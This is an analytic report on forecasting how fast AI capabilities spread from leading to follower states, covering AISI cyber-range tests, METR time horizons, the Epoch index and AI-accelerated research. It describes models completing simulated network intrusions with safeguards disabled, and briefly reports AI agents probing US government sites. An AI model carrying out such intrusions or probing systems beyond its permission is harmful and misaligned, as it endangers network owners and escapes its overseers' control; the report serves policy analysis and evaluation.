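# Forecasting how fast AI capabilities spread among states, for security planning

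## What is being forecast, and for which decisions

Forecasting the spread of AI capabilities among states means estimating when governments that do not lead in AI will be able to do what the leader already can. Defence ministries, intelligence services and trade regulators want these estimates because they set budgets and laws years in advance, while the leading AI systems change within months. Analysts use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a capability from the state or firm that had it first to others. The lag is how many months after the leader a follower reaches the same measured capability.

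### Models, weights and access

The systems at issue are large models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer finds the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. For weeks or months, computers feed the model text, code and images, compare its outputs with the desired ones, and adjust the weights slightly after each comparison. After training, the weights stay fixed, and computers use them to calculate a reply to each user's request, which takes much less work than training. The calculation that goes into training or running a model is called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

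Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely kept their strongest models on servers they control, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Customers send requests over the internet without receiving the weights, so the company can watch for misuse, refuse a task or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can undo such a release. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies, and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor their use.

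The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, including unreleased ones. Developers hold some models back, as Anthropic has done by restricting access to its Mythos model for fear of misuse. Outsiders see only what a company releases or lets an institute test, so published measurements can understate the frontier.

In late 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. There are few major developers in other countries, and France's Mistral AI is the best known. The Chinese firms have mostly released their models' weights. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's industry puts more effort into efficient models and wide adoption than into racing to build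 the most capable one, partly because it has less access to large-scale compute and capital.

### Building, obtaining and fielding

A claim that a country "has" advanced AI is almost useless to a planner unless it specifies whether the country has built, obtained or fielded the capability. To build a capability, a state's own firms or laboratories must train the model, which takes chips, electricity, researchers and money. To obtain one, the state needs only a model trained by someone else, whose weights it can download, buy or steal. Renting access to a foreign company's server is a weaker form of obtaining, because the supplier can end it. A state has fielded a capability when its forces or agencies use it in operations, not just in a test.

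Many years can pass between when a military technology can first be built and when a state can use it well, as the aircraft carrier shows. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the British Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but treated it mainly as a base for aircraft that spotted targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in the battleship, recognized it as a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. When Horowitz wrote, China had spent two decades on carrier operations and was only starting to become competent. A forecast made in 1918 that considered only who could build a carrier would have missed the navies that went on to use it best.

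A state can also field AI systems before it can build leading models. The 2025 edition of the US intelligence agencies' annual threat report discussed at length Russia's pioneering use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). No Russian firm is among the main frontier developers, so a ranking of states by their best model would not have shown the military use that worried those agencies most.

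### How far ahead a decision has to look

The dated cases below give a rough idea of how long security decisions take. Each is a single case, and other programmes and treaties have moved faster or slower. Export controls, in the second row, require a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to named countries or users.

| Decision | A dated case | Forecast it needs |
|---|---|---|
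| Civil defence of computer networks | Security updates and revised risk assessments: days to months | One year |
| Export controls | US rule on advanced chips, October 2022; broad revision, October 2023 | One year to adjust a rule, three to design one |
| Treaties | Chemical Weapons Convention: open for signature January 1993, in force April 1997 | Three years for the talks, ten for the terms |
| Weapons procurement | F-35 fighter: contract October 2001, first squadron ready July 2015 | Ten years |

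AISI's tests of hacking skill give a sense of how fast AI capabilities advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. By comparison, the F-35 took almost fourteen years to get from contract to first squadron, and a treaty that opened for signature when models could barely complete beginner-level tasks could easily still be waiting to enter into force.

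A one-year forecast can name particular models and give timings in months. It suits people who patch hospital networks, brief ministers or decide whether last year's chip rule still covers the right chips. A three-year forecast suits people designing an export rule or funding a national data centre, because a chip sold today will still be in use then and the seller cannot take it back. A ten-year forecast can estimate which states will have the compute and the people, and roughly what a given level of capability will cost, but only within a wide range and without naming models.

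Two of the decisions do not fit on one row. Civil defence includes slow work as well as fast. A water company may keep the same control equipment for decades, so replacing it belongs with the ten-year decisions. Weapons planning is mostly slow, but a weapon's software can change quickly. Horowitz points out that the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it, since the difference is software. A planner who orders an airframe therefore needs a ten-year forecast for the airframe and a new one-year forecast each year for the software a rival might load into its own aircraft.

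### What US intelligence agencies forecast in March 2026

The US agencies work mostly at the short end of this range. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, is required by law to report on threats each year. Its 2026 report, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, covers threats "primarily during the next year" and draws on information available as of 14 March 2026.

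ODNI describes AI as a defining technology for the century and says the United States has a first-mover advantage that other powers' progress is now challenging. It names China as the most capable competitor and says China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030 and is pushing adoption at home and abroad. ODNI reports that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, but it describes help with weapons design, cyber operations and more autonomous uncrewed vehicles only as potential uses. It also expects the American lead, including in chip design, to drive other powers to build their own AI industries, but it does not estimate when any of them might succeed.

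This gives a forecaster little to work with. The only target year in the AI section is 2030, which is a Chinese goal rather than an estimate of when China or anyone else will have a particular capability. The agencies look further ahead on missiles in the same document, projecting that the number threatening US territory will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The difference is probably because missile programmes have factories and test flights to count and advance only as fast as procurement allows, while AI offers less to count and moves faster. As a result, the public assessment offers little to anyone planning AI policy past 2027.

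In her spoken statement to senators, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that AI would likely accelerate cyber threats. She cited an extortion campaign of August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One reported that she described a China-run operation, but in the official transcript she refers only to "cyber actors". Anyone using the campaign as evidence of what a state can do needs to know which account is right.

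The assessment quickly became outdated. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 24 days after the information cut-off, and AISI found that the model could carry out a full simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done. This suggests that an annual cycle is too slow for AI even when the forecast reaches only a year ahead, though it does not make the assessment a bad one.

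### What the 2018 studies expected

Much of the reasoning about AI and the balance of power goes back to 2018, when Horowitz and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked who would gain from AI. Both started from the view that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a missile, because it improves many other things and private companies develop it for profit. Horowitz compared railways with stealth aircraft. Railways carried armies as well as freight, but commerce paid for building them everywhere, so no country could keep an advantage in them for long. Few countries managed to copy stealth aircraft, which were expensive, complex and had only military uses. If the algorithms that armies want are close to the ones that companies sell, AI should spread the way railways did, and being first should matter less.

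CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted a contest with many more players than the Cold War space race, and listed Israel, Russia, Singapore and South Korea among the countries investing. Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead or follow quickly. A companion report, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), added that machine learning could make advanced hacking possible for small organisations and even individuals.

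Horowitz did not present any of this as a confident prediction. He also described the opposite case, in which only the richest companies and countries could afford the computing power needed for new algorithms, and AI added to their advantage. His wider theory, that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires, allowed for either result. He was also writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as recognising objects in drone footage, whereas a single present-day model can write software, summarise intelligence and attack a network.

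Both of his cases have come partly true, at different stages of a model's life cycle. Training has followed the expensive case. The models that AISI named in its 2026 results on simulated network attacks, including results it published with its American counterpart, come from Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. None come from Brazil or Singapore. This is weak evidence by itself, because AISI chooses which models to test and picks strong ones, but it fits ODNI's observation that only a few regions can develop and manufacture advanced chips.

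The ability to run trained models has spread more widely than the ability to train them. In 2018, CNAS noted that running a trained model might take orders of magnitude less hardware than training it, and that access for everyone else could then depend on who creates the algorithms and whether they are willing to export them. Leading American firms don't release the weights of their best models, but several Chinese firms do, so most governments depend heavily on a handful of Chinese companies for strong models they can run themselves. If those companies stopped releasing weights, the spread that the 2018 studies expected would slow sharply, regardless of chip prices.

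### The example question

The methods are easier to follow and check when applied to a question with a definite answer. The question used here is when a state outside the United States and China could run, on hardware it controls, a model able to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. A model first completed that attack in April 2026.

AISI calls the test The Last Ones. It is a cyber range, a mock network that can be attacked without real harm. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the test. The attacker starts with initial access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this requires chaining together reconnaissance, exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and other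 credentials, moving from machine to machine, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model works through a standard agent program, which lets it issue commands, read the results and decide what to try next, and it uses a common toolkit for security testers. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

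| Model | Weights | Full completions | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | Closed | None by April 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (US) | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | Closed | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | Open | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The figures for July and for the Chinese models come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two bodies tested the American models with safeguards switched off. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), so other organisations can run the model on their own machines.

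Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between well under 1% and about 45%. The average number of steps separates the models better, and Kimi K3 is far behind the leaders on that measure. A single attempt is fairly cheap. AISI put a full run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. Those are rental prices, however, and the question is about a state using its own hardware.

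The test is also easier than a real attack, because nobody defends the network, the attacker faces no penalty for tripping an alarm, and the designers planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no planted route. Those two OpenAI models, again with their safeguards disabled, broke into it on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The 32-step test therefore no longer measures the frontier, but it is still a good way to track followers,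 because its results already cover both closed and open-weight models.

Several terms in the question need defining before anyone can score an answer. "Hardware it controls" means servers in the state's own custody, run by its own staff, and excludes a rented account with a foreign cloud company. "Could run" means the state has the weights, the machines and the people, whether or not it has announced a test. "Able to complete" needs a threshold. A lenient one is one completion in ten attempts within the 100-million-token ceiling. A strict one is six in ten, the lower of the two rates for the strongest American models in July. Under the lenient threshold, the date may already have passed, in the summer of 2026, for any state with suitable servers and the staff to operate them. No published result for an open-weight model comes close to the strict threshold.

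## Forecasting how fast the leading systems will advance

A planner who wants to know what AI capabilities follower states will have in three years first needs to forecast the leader's progress. Some forecasters ask experts when they expect particular capabilities to arrive. Most extrapolate by measuring the best systems at several dates, fitting a curve and extending it. Others model the inputs to AI progress, such as compute and researchers, and work out how fast each can grow.

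### How METR and Epoch AI measure progress

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025) calculated it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and having AI models attempt the same ones. METR reported in its summary of the paper (2025) that the time experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

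METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In simplified form:

P = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

P is the chance of success, T is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With H at 16 hours and b at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a four-hour task, 50% on a 16-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. Anthropic's Mythos Preview roughly fits these values. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours.

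The formula can be checked against AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. The formula gives Mythos Preview a 44% chance of finishing, and the model finished in three of ten attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That implies a 38% chance, yet Opus 4.6 had never finished the attack as of April 2026. A time horizon measured on software tasks is only a loose guide to hacking skill.

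The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground. Epoch AI, a research institute, takes models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and assumes that each model has one underlying capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known test scores. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale if other models took both tests. Epoch set the units arbitrarily by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150, so only differences in points mean anything.

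Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

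### From a doubling time to a forecast

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its value after time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. The table starts from 16 hours and uses three doubling times that forecasters have proposed. The last column converts each into ECI points with the five-point rule.

| Doubling time | Basis | After one year | After three years | ECI points a year |
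|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's series since 2019 | 58 hours | 770 hours | 9 |
| Four months | Later readings in 2026 | 128 hours | 8,200 hours | 15 |
| 89 days | METR's series since 2024 | 275 hours | 81,000 hours | 21 |

METR (2026) published both the slowest and the fastest rates in January, with version 1.1 of its measure. The slowest is fitted to seven years of models and the fastest only to recent ones, so a forecaster who thinks the recent burst is temporary should lean towards the slowest, 196 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to that release, makes a case for a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers could multiply the compute they used for it while it took up a small share of their total. Once that share is large, the compute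 for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

The 89-day figure suits someone who thinks that methods changed for good in 2024 or that AI is now speeding up its own development. The best central estimate is four months, mainly because two differently built measures support it: METR's plot, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the ECI conversion. However, the two measures cover some of the same models, and both favor tasks that a computer can mark.

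Over one year, the choice of rate changes the forecast by a factor of about five, from a week and a half of full-time work to seven weeks. Over three years, it changes the forecast by a factor of about 100, from four or five months of work to about 40 years. The 40-year figure is not a sound basis for planning, and no existing test could check it. But the wider range shows why an extrapolation that is useful for a one-year decision is of very little use for a three-year one.

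The starting value is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. A planner's forecast could therefore be off by a year even with the right growth rate.

Past forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about three. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed too low. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6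 came out weeks later at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She had adjusted the long-run trend slightly upwards, which was reasonable given the data she had.

### Models built from inputs

A trend line doesn't explain its own slope, so it can't be used to predict when the slope will change. Input-based models are an attempt to explain it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. By one measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. This lowers costs for followers as well as leaders.

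In their baseline model, human researchers and existing AI systems together find improvements in efficiency. Efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the next systems are, and those systems then help find the next improvements. An elasticity measures the strength of each link: the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The test for acceleration is whether

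(effect of efficiency on further improvements) + (effect of AI capability on improvements × effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

The first term is usually below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more researchers. As an invented example, suppose the first term is 0.5 and the two links in the second are 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying the links gives 0.3, so the total is 0.8, and without extra staff or compute, percentage growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.6 rises to 1.1, the total becomes 1.05 and percentage growth speeds up even without those additions, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

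They estimate that the real threshold is a 15% rise in research productivity for each one-point gain in AI capability on the ECI. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents arrived. The shortfall is large: at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, 9% compounds to a 3.3-fold annual gain in productivity, and 15% to a 7.1-fold gain. But they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

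Several things could slow the loop even if the return keeps rising. Companies may run short of human judgement, good data, or compute for experiments and for running the AI researchers themselves. Training compute may also grow more slowly once power and capital become scarce. Input-based forecasts are therefore most useful for identifying what would change the pace of progress. They are poor at predicting dates because nobody outside the companies knows most of the elasticities.

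The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, combines the two approaches. Its AI Futures Model extends the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI could take over coding, then simulates how automated research would feed back into progress. A METR researcher has published a simpler version, which forecasts when AI could do nearly all AI research (METR, 2026). Because the full model relies on time horizons, the forecaster must choose how long a task AI has to complete before it can replace an engineer, and reasonable choices differ by orders of magnitude.

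Observers grading the *AI 2027* scenario late in 2026 reached opposite verdicts, but both can be right because they graded different things. The blogger thezvi looked at the pace of AI research and, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks it is speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam looked at how much real work AI can finish unaided. He thinks the original scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100, though he notes that the group behind it has since updated its forecasts.

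### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The companies' own figures show AI doing much more research work in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents, models that carry out multi-step work by themselves, succeed at tasks of different lengths. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but these figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

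A rising share of automated work does not by itself mean faster progress. Suppose AI does half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole project then takes 54% as long, so it runs only 1.85 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff at Anthropic told METR the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them casually in polls and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

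METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a lower figure. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's later Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models on one well-defined task, so it cannot show how much either adds to a whole company's research.

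The dispute over Anthropic's overall pace of progress has centred on whether AI has doubled it. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger security in place by then (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August 2026 it reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report had a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

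Newer evidence has largely superseded the August finding. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered ratios of 1.3 and 3 both possible. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As thezvi points out, public models alone show a jump at Mythos and otherwise a fairly steady pace, and the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

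METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check that share because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

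For a national forecast, a doubled rate is probably too high. A company can speed up by catching up with its rivals without advancing the frontier, and Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's gain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. At 1.4 times Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would gain about 20 points a year, close to the 89-day row of the table. OpenAI's gain of 16.4 points a year is only 1.17 times Epoch's rate.

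All of this is consistent with the findings of Cunningham and colleagues, whose test holds staff and compute constant. Companies keep adding both, so AI can speed up research considerably even while the loop is too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction using a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. If each gain produces 0.6 of a further gain in the next development cycle, the total levels off at 2.5 times the original gain. If the number is above 1, the gains compound. A company could pass 1 before anyone noticed faster progress, so a normal-looking trend doesn't prove that the loop is weak.

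If the loop did become self-sustaining, a constant doubling time would be the wrong model. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After a year the horizon would be about 169 hours, compared with 128 under a constant four-month doubling time, a difference too small to detect given METR's current error bars. The formula reaches infinity at 40 months, so it cannot describe real progress that far ahead.

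### How extrapolation fails

As models improve, tests run out of tasks hard enough to measure them. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which is why its interval was so wide, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks. The 16 hours in the table is therefore closer to a lower bound than a measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evaluations in November, and Newsroom America reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check still looked exponential, but the models did worse on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

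The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. According to Lee's figures, the leading models went from four minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, so a fit that includes those models may make progress look faster than it was. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, which gives some support to forecasts that start at 16 hours.

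Test software can affect a score as much as the model does. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using software adapted to OpenAI's models, and 62.7% using the benchmark's neutral software. Plotting the 99.9% after a series of scores from the neutral software would show a jump that came partly from the change in software. Scoring rules have a similar effect. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cuts Mythos Preview's horizon from 16 hours to four.

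The largest gap is between tests and ordinary work. Naam calculates from company data that AI does real research tasks with 80% reliability only up to about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the ECI were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. That would explain much of the gap but leave a factor of three or four. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, gives some likely reasons for the rest. METR's original tasks were scored automatically and involved no other agents, and few penalized mistakes. He also objects that METR drew its human timings from a small, biased sample. These criticisms weaken the claim that a 16-hour horizon means two days of staff work more than they weaken the estimated growth rate, although Naam argues that real-work horizons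 are also growing more slowly.

Companies can also pause training or cancel a release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

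If all progress stops for a time p, the formula becomes H0 × 2^((t − p)/d). With a four-month doubling time, a two-week halt lowers the one-year forecast from 128 hours to 118, and a three-month halt lowers it to 76. A halt of about four and a half months would lower it to 58, the forecast under the slow doubling time. The pauses of 2026 therefore matter less than the choice of doubling time. These calculations also overstate the pauses' effect, because the companies did not all stop together and research continued. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October.

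Pauses in releases distort the public record of progress more than they affect progress at the frontier. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which left a gap in releases until GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November (thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). A trend line fitted in October would have shown a slowdown, while one fitted in December might show a surge. A longer pause is possible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

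### What a planner should take over

For decisions a year ahead, a planner can use a doubling time of four months as the central case, 196 days as the slow case and 89 days as the fast case, and should rerun the calculation each quarter. The ECI is the easiest public check. A gain of about nine points in a year across all companies would favour the slow case, and a gain of 20 or more would favour the fast case. A single release is too noisy to show which case is right, especially after a pause.

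Some evidence would justify changing the range itself. If researchers found that each ECI point was adding 15% or more to research productivity, the planner should replace the constant doubling time with one that shrinks. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. A shortage of power or chips at several leading companies, or a joint pause of more than three months, would be a reason to move towards the slow case.

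The fast case is more plausible for some tasks than for others. A computer can check whether an attempt to break into a network succeeded, which makes the task well suited to training. A defence ministry should therefore take rapid growth in this skill seriously. Intelligence assessment and campaign planning depend more on judgement, and METR's November results on judgement were weak. For these tasks, a planner should start from success rates on real work and treat the benchmark horizon as an upper limit.

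## Measuring how many months one country trails another

A planner who knows how many months a state trails the leader can turn a forecast for the leading systems into a forecast for that state. Estimates published in 2026 put China two to ten months behind the United States, and some describe the gap as only a few per cent. Much of this spread comes from analysts measuring different things.

### Score gaps and time gaps

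An analyst can state a gap as a difference in score at one date or as a lag in months. The two figures can move differently. In the invented example below, the leader's odds of solving a test question triple every six months, and the follower reaches every level exactly six months later. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of three.)

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
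|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 40% | 27 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 86% | 67% | 19 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 95% | 86% | 9 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 6 months |

The follower's lag behind the leader, measured in time, has not shrunk. The gap between their scores shrinks because scores cannot exceed 100%, but the leader's odds are three times the follower's in every row.

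Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, publishes the gap in test scores. Its October figure put the best Chinese model 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap had been 9% in May and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China gained ground on this test, but converting the 3% gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as a sign that Chinese models caught up rapidly, and a planner should check whether such claims refer to scores or months.

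On a scale without a ceiling, the gap in points can instead grow while the lag in months stays the same. At Epoch's growth rate of 14 points a year on the ECI, a six-month lag leaves the follower seven points behind. If the leader speeds up to 20 points a year, the same lag produces a ten-point gap, and the follower appears to be losing ground even though it is keeping pace.

Changes to an index also distort score gaps. In August, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60 on the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). By late November, the best Chinese model had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Artificial Analysis had changed its methods in between, so the gap's growth from three points to 18 does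 not measure how much further China fell behind.

### How CAISI gets from test results to months

The most detailed public method comes from CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

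P = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI's formula is close to the ECI formula but leaves out the separate steepness for each benchmark, because the simpler version predicts well.

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: one in hacking, two in software engineering, two in natural sciences, one in abstract reasoning and three in mathematics. Every domain has equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as the one hacking test. Two of the nine are not public. CAISI wrote one, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other is a restricted set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

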